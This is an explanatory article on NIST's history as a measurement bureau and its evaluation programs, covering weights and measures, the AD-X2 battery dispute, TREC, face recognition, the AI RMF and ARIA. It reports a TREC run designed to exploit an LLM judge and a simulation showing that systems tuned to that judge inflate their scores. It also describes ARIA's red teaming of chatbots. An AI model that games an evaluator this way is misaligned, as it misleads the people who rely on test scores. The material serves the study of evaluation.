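# NIST as a measurement institution: its history and its AI evaluation programs

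## The measurement bureau founded in 1901

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement laboratory of the United States government and an agency of the Department of Commerce. Congress created it on March 3, 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, and renamed it in 1988. Its scientists keep the national references for mass, length, time, temperature and electricity, check other people's instruments against them, and sit on the committees where industry agrees on specifications. NIST has very little power to regulate. In recent decades its staff have also tested search and face recognition software, and they now test advanced AI models. Whether a score from such a test is a measurement, as a weight in kilograms is, depends on the requirements for measurement, which the bureau worked out on scales, lamps and thermometers.

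### Why Congress wanted a bureau

The Constitution gave Congress power over weights and measures, but Congress did little with it for most of the nineteenth century. A small Office of Weights and Measures had existed since 1836 within the Treasury's Coast Survey. NIST's *Measures for Progress*, the official history of the bureau's first fifty years, attributes the neglect to a general reluctance to spend federal money on science. People relied on local standards instead. Scientists and engineers complained about this for years. According to NIST's *The Founding*, one of them had to contend with eight different "authoritative" values for the gallon.

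Merchants had long put up with confusion over measurement. The electrical industry found it harder because its customers could measure what they bought only with a meter, and the lack of standards often led its firms into court. In 1884 Congress spent $7,500 on a national conference of electricians, which recommended a federal agency to verify electrical and other measuring instruments, but Congress took no action.

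The weights and measures office had a staff of seven, including a messenger and a watchman, when Samuel Stratton, a physicist from the University of Chicago, arrived in 1899. In the year to June 1900, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*, the office compared 65 thermometers and 69 surveyors' tapes and verified 772 sugar flasks, on a budget of $9,410. It could not compare thermometers below 0 °C or above 50 °C. It depended on the national laboratories of Germany and England for alternating-current instruments and light standards.

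Stratton drew up two plans, one for a bigger weights and measures office and one for an institution covering measurement throughout physics. His superiors preferred the second. Its model was the Reichsanstalt, the German physical laboratory at Charlottenburg, where an American professor, Henry Carhart, had spent several months in 1899. Carhart's report included floor plans, and Stratton seems to have followed it closely. Britain's new National Physical Laboratory added to the pressure to create an American one.

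The statute itself, *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901), takes up less than two pages. Congress assigned the bureau these functions:

- custody of the national standards
- comparison of the standards used in science, industry, commerce and education with those of the government
- construction of standards where necessary
- testing and calibration of measuring apparatus
- "the solution of problems which arise in connection with standards"
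- determination of physical constants and properties of materials, where accurate data were important and nobody else could supply them

Stratton had written the clause about "problems" and interpreted it broadly, since almost anything in industry involves a standard. The bureau could work for federal, state and city governments and for any firm, school or individual that needed standards, charging private customers a fee. No clause required anyone to use its standards.

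The act provided for 14 salaried posts. Stratton started with 11 or 12 people (NIST's own accounts differ) and had 58 by 1904. When he left in 1922, the staff was nearly 1,000, and Greenhouse, in *NIST*, credits much of that growth to military research during the First World War. The bureau became NIST in 1988 and took on new responsibilities, at a time when foreign competition worried American industry.

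### What a measurement needs

A few terms from metrology, the science of measurement, matter for NIST's later work. A unit, such as the kilogram, is an agreed amount of a quantity, used to express other amounts of it. A laboratory standard is an object or apparatus that embodies a unit, such as a metal cylinder of known mass or a coil of known resistance. ("Standard" can also mean a written specification, such as one for the thread on a hose coupling, and the bureau has worked with both kinds.) Calibration compares an instrument, or a lesser standard, with a better standard to find how far off it is. Measurement uncertainty is a stated range within which the measurer believes the true value lies. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a recognized reference, with an uncertainty stated at each step.

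A state inspector tests a grocer's scale by putting a 1 kg weight on the pan. The state's laboratory has calibrated that weight against the state's own standard, which NIST has calibrated. NIST's kilogram is traceable to the international one. In the bureau's early years, the international kilogram was a platinum-iridium cylinder at Sèvres, outside Paris, and the bureau held two copies of it. Since 2019, a fixed value of the Planck constant has defined the kilogram instead of the cylinder.

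Now put some illustrative numbers on one link. Suppose the state's standard has an uncertainty of 3 mg, and the balance that compares it with the inspector's weight adds another 4 mg. Adding the two to get 7 mg would be too gloomy, because it assumes that both errors are at their worst and point the same way. If the errors are independent they partly cancel on average, and the rule is to add their squares and take the root:

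√(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 mg

So the inspector's weight is 1 kg, give or take 5 mg. The rule fails if the errors have a common cause, such as one bad thermometer used for both corrections, and the total can then rise toward 7 mg.

The next step down the chain, the grocer's scale, shows why laboratories build the chain in tiers. If the scale is good only to 1 g, or 1,000 mg, the combined uncertainty is √(1,000² + 5²), or about 1,000.01 mg, so the contribution from everything above the scale is negligible. In NIST's equivalent example of a machine shop in 1904, the company needed a master standard good to a ten-thousandth of an inch to work to a thousandth, and the bureau's reference standard had to be ten times finer again. Each tenfold step adds only about half a percent to the uncertainty of the one below.

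A sound measurement therefore needs a defined quantity, a shared reference, and a stated uncertainty. The reference need not be perfect. In its early work on light, the bureau found that the Hefner lamp, which laboratories abroad generally accepted as a primary standard, had too many defects for accurate work. It instead assigned a value to a number of ordinary carbon-filament lamps. The value was arbitrary, but the lamps allowed very exact comparisons. When manufacturers sent in sample lamps they had rated at 16 candlepower, the bureau measured values from 15.4 to 17.6.

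Defining a quantity can be the hardest part of measuring it. Mass has an accepted definition, but many things that people want to test do not. A construct is the quality that a tester wants to measure, such as waterproofness, as distinct from the score that the test yields. In the summer of 1942 the bureau tested a paint called Aquella on four masonry walls and rated two of them excellent and two good. After further tests in May 1943 it rated three good and one poor. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* reports that nobody disputed either set of readings. But a reading after two months of exposure is weak evidence about whether a cellar will stay dry, and New York City's Board of Standards and Appeals approved the paint based on the first report alone.

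### Getting standards used without compulsion

The bureau could not order anyone to use an accurate scale, so for everyday trade it had to work through the states, which could. Stratton first invited state weights and measures officials to Washington in 1903, but the meeting did not take place, reportedly because the states had no travel money. In January 1905, he and Louis Fischer, who ran the bureau's weights and measures work, brought together 11 people from seven states and the District of Columbia.

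Several states had laws that their own officials described as "practically a dead letter." Some representatives did not know where their states' standards were. One state had lost its set in a fire years before and had never found the $550 to replace it.

The group agreed to keep meeting. By 1907 it included 17 states and had begun drafting a model law for legislatures to adopt. It also voted unanimously that the bureau should have more power to make the state laws effective, but the bureau could not take that on. Stratton turned to publicity instead. With $10,000 from Congress, his inspectors visited every state and tested scales and measures in 3,220 stores. The errors tended to favor the storekeeper. Almost a hundred magazine articles followed, and New Jersey and then other states enacted the model law. A bolder proposal, that the bureau certify all weighing and measuring apparatus sold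 in the country, failed.

NIST still supplies the references, test methods and training, and the states still handle enforcement. The meeting of 11 grew into the National Conference on Weights and Measures, which had more than 3,000 participants by 2001, according to NIST's *The Founding*.

Government purchasing gave the bureau a second way to influence industry, more or less by accident. Federal offices bought about a million light bulbs a year, and the bulbs kept burning out. In 1904 a purchasing agency sent a shipment to the bureau, which rejected three-quarters of it. Other agencies began sending paint, cement, paper and ink. Between 1905 and 1910 the annual number of tests rose from 16,500 to almost 50,000, and the government's share of them rose from 26 to 70 percent. The bureau did not publish results by brand, but they became known anyway, and manufacturers came to the laboratory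 to learn how to pass. The government bought only about 1 percent of the country's light bulbs, but Carhart, looking back in 1911, thought the tests had improved the quality of the other 99 percent too.

Voluntary industry standards, which a trade or professional body agrees on and firms or cities may choose to adopt, were the slowest route. In February 1904 a fire destroyed 1,526 buildings in Baltimore while engine companies from other cities stood by with hoses that did not fit the hydrants. The bureau collected more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling, and in 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, with the bureau's concurrence, adopted one as the national standard. Nine years later 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns had converted, and by 1924 the number had reached 700. The technical problem had taken about a year to solve, but adoption then depended on who would pay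 to replace the old hose.

### The AD-X2 affair

The bureau's influence depended on people believing its test results, and a seller whose product failed had good reason to attack them. By 1952, testing for regulators cost the bureau about $25,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of its budget, but the director nearly lost his job over it.

AD-X2 was a powder that a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold as a treatment for weak car batteries. It was a mixture of magnesium and sodium sulfates (Epsom and Glauber's salts). The bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. It had said so in a 1931 circular that named no brands. Ritchie wanted AD-X2 exempted from this finding. He had a well-known chemist as a consultant and many satisfied customers, and in the second half of 1951 his distributors got 28 senators to write to the bureau.

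The bureau's conduct had flaws. Its policy was to test commercial products only at another agency's request and to keep brand names out of its publications. George Vinal, its battery chief, tested AD-X2 on his own initiative in January 1949, yet he still cited the policy when asked for a test that June. In 1950 the bureau let the National Better Business Bureau, a private body, name the product in a bulletin.

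In 1952 the new director, Allen Astin, agreed to a trial based on Ritchie's procedure. The staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell which plates came from treated batteries. Ritchie replied that the bureau had not followed his instructions on when to dilute the acid.

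In December 1952, a Senate committee announced that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had vindicated the product, but MIT had not drawn that conclusion. Its researchers had used very dilute acid, like that in a nearly dead battery. When the bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of the eight reported effects, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging.

Many mechanics swore by the additive because they saw batteries recover after treatment. But the instructions called for a slow charge, which can revive a sluggish battery with or without the powder, and a customer who treated only one battery had no untreated one to compare it with. Astin wanted to know whether the additive did anything that careful charging would not, while the senators were asking something closer to whether buyers were happy. A better laboratory test could not have settled which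 question mattered. *Political currents* (Martin, 2025), a historian's account of the affair, adds that the bureau inferred years of performance on the road from short laboratory runs, using statistical methods that few legislators could follow. Even so, the evidence heavily favored the bureau. It included Army field trials on 200 batteries, with untreated ones for comparison, which also showed no benefit.

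On February 24, 1953, the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent." The new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, had the order suspended within days. On March 24 an assistant secretary told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough, because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place."

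Scientists took this to mean that test results should suit the customer. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. The American Physical Society (APS) protested, and Astin defended the bureau's work before some 500 physicists at an APS meeting on May 1 (APS, 2024). Weeks had already backed down on April 17, the day before the resignation was to take effect, announcing that Astin would stay while the National Academy of Sciences looked into the matter. In October the academy endorsed both the tests and the bureau's conduct, and Astin remained director until 1969.

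Ritchie did not lose either. The Senate committee declared it unresolved whether AD-X2 worked, and the Post Office cited that view when it permanently dropped the fraud order. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory for scientists that did not depend on persuading the government about batteries. He credits it with securing about seventy years of considerable autonomy for federal science.

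That autonomy rested on custom, since by law the director still served at the president's pleasure. No director before Astin had been asked to resign, and after 1953 any secretary could see the trouble such a request might cause. In June 1953 an editorial in *Physics Today* had argued that the bureau should become an independent agency if the Commerce Department exposed it to commercial pressure, but it never became one. The department had also ordered the bureau that spring to stop distributing its reports on battery additives, and as far as NIST could establish decades later, nobody ever lifted the ban.

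## Shared tests for text search and face recognition, 1992 to 2026

NIST has mostly tested software through shared tests, unlike the AD-X2 trials, which set one laboratory against one seller. It sets a task, explains the procedure before anyone submits, and runs or scores every entry on the same data with the same metric. Entry is open and voluntary. NIST publishes the scores but sets no pass mark, so buyers must decide what score is good enough. It has used this design for text search since 1992 and for face recognition over much of the same period.

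### TREC and the test collection

In 1991 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, asked NIST for a large body of test material for a text search project called Tipster. NIST also offered to run a workshop, which became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), held every year since 1992. Voorhees (2007) writes in *TREC* that before the conference began, research groups used different data and measures, and their document sets were so small that commercial operators doubted the findings would hold for their own collections.

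TREC took its method from Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. Librarians in the 1950s argued about indexing schemes largely on philosophical grounds, and Cleverdon tested four of them against each other. Robertson (2008) recounts in *On the history of evaluation in IR* that the scheme in last place moved to first after a change in how its card index represented the entries. Implementation had mattered at least as much as the principles in dispute. The Cranfield work, which ended in 1966, left a collection of 1,400 documents, 225 requests, and judgments of which documents answered which request.

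Researchers call such a package a test collection: a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and relevance judgments linking the two. A standard TREC collection has 50 topics and 800,000 to a million documents, far too many for anyone to read in full for every topic. Reading a random sample would not help, because relevant documents are so rare that the sample would contain almost none. TREC uses pooling instead:

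1. Each participating system ranks the documents for each topic, and its owners send the rankings to NIST.
2. NIST takes the top documents from each ranking, usually 100, and merges them into one pool per topic, dropping duplicates.
3. A human assessor reads everything in the pool and marks each document relevant or not relevant.
4. NIST treats every document outside the pool as not relevant and scores the rankings.

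The basic scores are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. In a toy example, three systems each contribute their top three documents to a pool. These nine entries include only six different documents, A to F. The assessor reads all six and finds A, B, D and F relevant. A year later, a fourth system retrieves a document G that nobody has judged.

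| System | Top three | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Second | B, D, E | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Third | A, D, F | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Later system | A, D, G | 2/3 | 2/4 |

If G is relevant and the assessor had read it, the later system would have had perfect precision and a recall of 3/5, level with the third system. Instead, it ties with the two weaker systems. Pooling is fair to the systems that contributed to the pool, but it is less fair to later systems when they find more relevant documents that the assessor never read.

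Assessors also disagree about which documents are relevant. Voorhees found in a 1998 experiment that these disagreements change systems' scores but hardly affect their ranking. Comparing TREC scores therefore gives good evidence that one system beats another on a given collection, but a single score means little on its own.

TREC scores from different years can't be compared to measure progress, because the topics and documents change. The SMART group, which had built search systems at Cornell University since the 1960s, therefore kept an unchanged copy of the system it had entered in each of the first eight TRECs and ran every copy on every year's collection. On each collection, the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. The experiment covered only one group's software, but Voorhees reports that SMART's results had tracked those of other entrants each year. The unchanged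 systems served as a fixed reference, much as the carbon-filament lamps had for the early bureau.

### Where pooling runs out

By 2007, nearly 300 groups had taken part in TREC, and it was clear that pooling would not scale indefinitely. The problem had appeared in a collection of about a million news articles that TREC assembled in 2005. Fifty runs (each one system's set of rankings) contributed their top 55 documents per topic to the pool. One run took its search terms from documents that assessors had judged relevant in an earlier collection, instead of relying on the words in the topic title. It found about 405 relevant documents that no other group found. Without its own contributions to the pool, its score would have dropped from 0.266 to 0.202.

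Most search systems rank documents containing words from the topic's title first. In a small collection they soon run out of such documents and return others, but in a large one these documents fill the whole pool of documents to be judged, and the assessor never sees relevant documents that use different vocabulary. A later system that is good at finding those will look worse than it is. Comparisons among the systems that contributed to the pool remain sound. The error can only lower a later system's score, so if that system still scores higher than the others, the result is valid.

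Researchers tried several remedies. In one method, assessors take the next document from whichever system has just supplied a relevant one. In a simulation, this found 79 percent of the relevant documents while assessors read only 48 percent of the irrelevant ones. That would let NIST look about twice as deep for the same money, but still not deep enough for collections of 25 million web pages. Random sampling reaches deeper and gives good estimates of average scores, but its effect on the bias was unknown. Narrower topics have fewer relevant documents to miss, but they test a less general kind of search.

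### Letting a language model judge

Human relevance judging for a typical TREC track, one of the conference's separate tasks, takes about six contractors two to four weeks, according to Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). A large language model can grade any number of documents and could also fill the gaps that pooling leaves. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) discusses the second use. Whether LLMs should make these judgments has been disputed since at least 2023, when the main concern raised in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* was that "LLMs are not people."

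TREC tested automated relevance judging in 2024, on a track for systems that retrieve passages for a language model to use in writing an answer. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's assessors with UMBRELA, a tool that has OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each passage from 0 to 3. The study covered 77 runs from 19 teams. UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 topics, while assessors working entirely by hand covered 27. The two methods ranked the systems in much the same order, although the humans were stricter, and the paper concluded that the tool could replace fully manual judging for this purpose. Two NIST staff co-wrote the paper, including Soboroff, who had published the opposite advice two months earlier.

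The headline statistic was a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau compares two rankings pair by pair, and they disagree on a share of pairs equal to (1 − tau)/2, here about 5.5 percent. But the field of about 75 systems included weak ones that any judge could spot. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) recalculated tau for the top 20 systems and got 0.51, meaning the human and machine rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. They concede that some of this disagreement may be noise, since only 27 topics were judged by hand, but it concerns the top systems, which researchers most want a test to separate.

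A Waterloo team had also entered a run designed to exploit an automatic judge. The team used GPT-4o to grade the best results of 15 preliminary runs and submitted them in order of grade. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every entrant using UMBRELA to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as judge, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with humans. The reordering improved the systems by human standards, so even honest developers would have good reason to adopt it, and the test would then stop working.

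Soboroff argues more generally that no system can score higher than the answer key. If a model writes the key, a better model that finds relevant passages the first one missed will lose points for them. He accepts that human keys also impose a ceiling. A model could be a useful judge if it had information that the entrants lack, such as human judgments on the same topics. In the bureau's terms, a reference has to be better than the instruments it checks, but here the model that writes the key may also be part of a system being tested.

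Work published in 2026 has mostly tried to establish when a model's relevance judgments are good enough. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) improved them by giving the model a full description of what the searcher wanted, like the one TREC gives its human assessors. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Portuguese-language search, found that models overrate relevance. It judged them adequate for comparing systems on metrics that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but inadequate for measuring precision and recall over the first ten results. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) proposes using the model's judgments when its confidence is high and sending the other cases to people. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes one team's entry in TREC's track, which was still running that year. On the evidence so far,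 a model can cheaply sort good systems from bad ones, but people are still needed to show that a new system beats the best existing one.

### Face recognition on sequestered photographs

TREC sends its documents to participants, whereas developers in the face recognition tests send their software to NIST. NIST runs the software on photographs it withholds from developers so that they cannot tune their systems to the test. For years NIST called the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), then split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers other processing and analysis of face images, such as estimating age.

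A recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. It can go wrong in two ways:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

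Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. In a test with a million pairs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person, a low threshold might accept 100 of the different-person pairs and reject 5 of the same-person pairs, for a false match rate of 0.01 percent and a false non-match rate of 0.5 percent. A higher threshold might accept 10 and reject 20, for rates of 0.001 percent and 2 percent. Neither setting is more accurate in general. The choice depends on the use, since a phone's owner can try again after being rejected, while a border gate that accepts an impostor defeats its purpose.

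### The 2019 demographic study

In December 2019, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported how these errors differ between groups of people. NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US police bookings, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings.

A demographic differential is a difference in an algorithm's error rate between groups. Rates of false positives (false matches) often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also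 higher for children and the elderly. Rates of false negatives (missed matches) usually differed by a factor of less than three, and the groups' relative rates varied between sets of photographs. Black people had the lowest rates in police photographs, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the poorer-quality border photographs.

Earlier research often missed the larger effect, the difference in false match rates between groups. Many academic studies adjusted the threshold for each group until those rates were equal, then compared false non-matches. Nearly all real systems use one threshold for everyone, so NIST did too.

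Several algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. The researchers suspected that the training data was the reason, but did not investigate causes. Some of the most accurate search algorithms in the test, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups, which shows that the technology can work without large differences.

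Industry and civil rights groups drew opposite conclusions from the study. Parker's 2020 paper for the Security Industry Association, *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, stressed those exceptions and the low absolute rates. One algorithm's false match rate for black women was ten times its rate for white men, but still only 0.1 percent. Civil rights groups took the study as confirmation that the software was biased, and emphasized the harm a single false match can do. Grother and colleagues themselves list false accusation, detention and deportation among the possible results.

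Much of this disagreement comes down to how many comparisons a system makes. Imagine searching a database of a million faces for a person who is not in it, with a false match rate of one in 10 million:

1,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.1 false matches per search

About one search in ten would then turn up an innocent person. A group with ten times the false match rate would average one false match per search, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one. This assumes that everybody in the database belongs to the same group as the person searched for, which matters because false matches are far more common between people of similar age, sex and race. It also assumes that the software makes a million separate comparisons, which some search algorithms do not.

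At Parker's false match rate of one in a thousand, a search against the 250 passengers on a flight, one of his examples, would produce an average of at most 0.25 false matches. A search against a million faces could produce 1,000, compared with 100 for white men. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for a search that size, but the gap between groups would probably remain. Police often use no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a person to review. The software's false positive differential then makes no difference, as both Parker and Grother's team point out, but the outcome depends on reviewers, whose accuracy varies widely.

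Parker also found that one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1 percent for people from Somalia but only 0.07 percent for people from neighboring Ethiopia, whose largest ethnic groups are closely related to Somalis. Mislabeled photographs or different cameras might explain part of the gap, and the study had used country of birth as a stand-in for race in all but the police photographs. This discrepancy is a fair reason to doubt the most extreme ratios, but it does not account for a pattern that appeared across most algorithms and several sets of photographs.

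### Results since 2019, and what they leave out

Before the study, NIST had already found that search software was at least 20 times more accurate in 2018 than in 2014. It now tracks differentials for each algorithm separately. In *FRTE Demographics*, with tables dated March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of three in 100,000. It then reports the best and worst rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. It also gives the ratio of worst to best and several other summaries, which it still labels drafts.

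NIST publishes no industry average. In 2019 Grother's team compared averaging across algorithms to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Whether the differentials have shrunk therefore depends on the product, and buyers need to look up the one they intend to use. NIST also notes that bad lighting or a badly aimed camera raises false negatives, which better photography can fix. False positive rates vary even when the photographs are excellent, so the developer has to reduce the variation, for instance by using more varied training data.

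A common objection is that these tests score algorithms, not deployments. NIST agrees that it does not test finished commercial products. One critic wrote that results from standardized portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios." Grother and colleagues replied that false positives were elevated even in high-quality images, that the border photographs were not high-quality portraits, and that many government systems do use standardized ones. This answers the point about image quality reasonably well for border control and police records, but not for video surveillance or pictures from the internet, which the study left out. It also leaves open how an agency sets its threshold, who is in its database, and what its staff do with a match. NIST's advice to owners is to test their own algorithm on their own images. (ARIA, a later NIST program, departs from accuracy scores altogether.)

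According to the 2019 study, no one had formally specified how large a differential is tolerable in any biometric application. NIST could report a hundredfold difference but had no limit to compare it with.

### The AI Technology Evaluation of 2026

In July 2026 NIST extended sequestered testing to newer AI with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The reason is contamination: a model trained on much of the internet may already have seen the questions in a public test, and the answers too. NIST (2026) lays out two ways to take part in its road map for the program. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit a model for NIST to run. The program opened with three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images and reply in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them:

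| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images used to control quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs misses against false alarms |

At launch, NIST had results from one example model and had scheduled the evaluation period to start in August. It plans to expand the program to hundreds of tests in four phases.

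NIST promises to publish a measure of uncertainty with every score. For a model that errs on 10 percent of the 10,000 genome trials, the 95 percent margin of error due to chance in selecting the trials would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. That margin applies to more trials of the same kind, not to another laboratory's images, let alone a different task. NIST warns users in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data.

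## The AI Risk Management Framework and the ARIA program, 2023 to 2026

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked NIST for guidance that any organization could use to manage the risks of AI. This was a broader task than NIST's search and face recognition tests, which measure how often software gets an answer right. NIST held three workshops, took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and released the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023.

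### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. The definition gives no formula for combining the two. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 10 chance of costing a company $10,000, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing it $1 million. Multiplying probability by cost gives $1,000 for both, but a small firm that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to worry more about the second fault.

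NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

The working part of the framework consists of four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to everything an organization does with AI, and the other three apply to particular systems. A retailer that wants software to rank job applicants might go through them like this:

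- Govern: The retailer names a manager who answers for the tool, and settles who can switch it off and how much error the company will accept.
- Map: Staff write down what the tool is for, whose applications it will rank, and what could go wrong. They learn that the supplier trained it on the records of past hires, most of them men.
- Measure: They run the tool on 200 old applications, half from men and half from women. It shortlists 30 of the men and 18 of the women, so women's selection rate is 0.6 times men's. They also check whether the people it ranks highly turned out to be good at the job.
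- Manage: The retailer decides whether to have the tool retrained, keep it only as an aid to a human recruiter, or drop it. If the tool stays, staff keep checking it.

The framework does not determine whether a ratio of 0.6 is acceptable. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but that limit came from employment law. The ratio also does not show whether the tool is worse than the recruiters it would replace. NIST lists the lack of a human baseline as one reason AI risk is hard to measure, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

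### Profiles, revisions and state laws

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors in documents called profiles. It published one for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) on July 26, 2024. The profile helps organizations identify the risks specific to these systems and suggests actions to manage them. NIST has also begun a profile for operators of critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it on April 7, 2026, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

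NIST is revising the framework. On July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST's website still described the new version as in progress. The instruction does not mention the seven characteristics, so it is unclear whether NIST must change the one on fairness.

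At least two states have given the framework some legal weight through safe harbors, which protect a company from some liability if it follows recognized practice. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online guide, lists Colorado, Texas and Virginia, but Virginia's governor vetoed such a bill in March 2025. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, gave a company a defense if it followed the framework and had found and corrected its own violation. Texas's 2025 act has a similar defense that names the generative AI profile.

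The arrangement resembles the one for weights and measures, in which NIST supplies the reference and the states enforce it. But an inspector can tell whether a grocer's scale is off by more than the law allows, while the framework sets no such limit, so a court would have to judge from a company's records whether it had managed its risks well enough.

### Qualities without metrics

One objection to the framework is that it names qualities without specifying how to measure them or how much of each is enough. Two retailers could buy the same hiring tool, test it differently, reach opposite conclusions, and both truthfully say that they had followed NIST's guidance. NIST acknowledges part of this, stating that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance," meaning the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear to achieve its aims.

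The argument for leaving limits out is that no single limit would suit every system. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender would not be acceptable in a tumor detector, and NIST wrote the framework for organizations of every size and sector. Limits chosen in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, would probably also have become outdated. In comments that a NIST official quoted in a 2026 keynote, IBM instead defended the framework as "a means of influencing AI policy alignment" between the United States and its allies. That is plausible, since governments can agree on a vocabulary more easily than on numbers, but it is not evidence that the framework makes any system safer.

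This defense is good for thresholds but weaker for metrics. In face recognition, NIST defines the false match rate exactly and lets the buyer decide what rate is tolerable. It could not do the same for most of the seven characteristics because there were no accepted methods of measuring them. NIST tried to develop some in its next program.

### Why accuracy does not show risk

NIST announced ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in May 2024. NIST (2024) described it as research to help evaluators improve their methods. ARIA's lead at the time told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the program was not meant for oversight or certification.

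*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the program. A system can do its job well and still contribute to harm, because its effect on people depends on more than its output. An evaluator also needs to know whether anyone sees the output, how they interpret it, whether they act on it, and what happens then. Suppose a meal planner wrongly puts peanuts in one recipe in a hundred. Its accuracy is 99 percent for every user, but the harm depends on whether the user has an allergy, notices the peanuts, and cooks the dish. Schwartz and colleagues call performance and risk orthogonal, or independent. This overstates the point, since a planner that never made the mistake would never cause this harm.

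ARIA examines each application in three ways:

- In model testing, an engineer runs a fixed script of prompts to confirm that the application can do what its developer claims.
- In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules.
- In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would.

Annotators then read the dialogues and answer a set of questions about each one. The red teamers and field testers also fill in questionnaires about their experience.

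### The pilot of 2025

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on a pilot to which five organizations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots, and annotators worked through 508 dialogues with them. NIST used three scenarios in which a harmless failure stands in for a serious one:

| Scenario | Example of a failure | What it stands in for |
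|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Revealing a plot twist | Releasing private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggesting an ingredient the user cannot eat | Harmful bias and other risks of personalization |
| Pathfinder | Giving a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu | Stating false information with confidence |

Withholding information that the user should have also counts as a failure, so an application cannot pass by refusing every request.

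The stand-ins let people attack an application without producing anything dangerous, but they may not predict serious failures. Developers work hard to stop models from giving out weapons instructions and have little reason to protect the ending of a television series. An application could easily reveal spoilers but withhold weapons instructions, or do the reverse if its developer had prepared it for this test.

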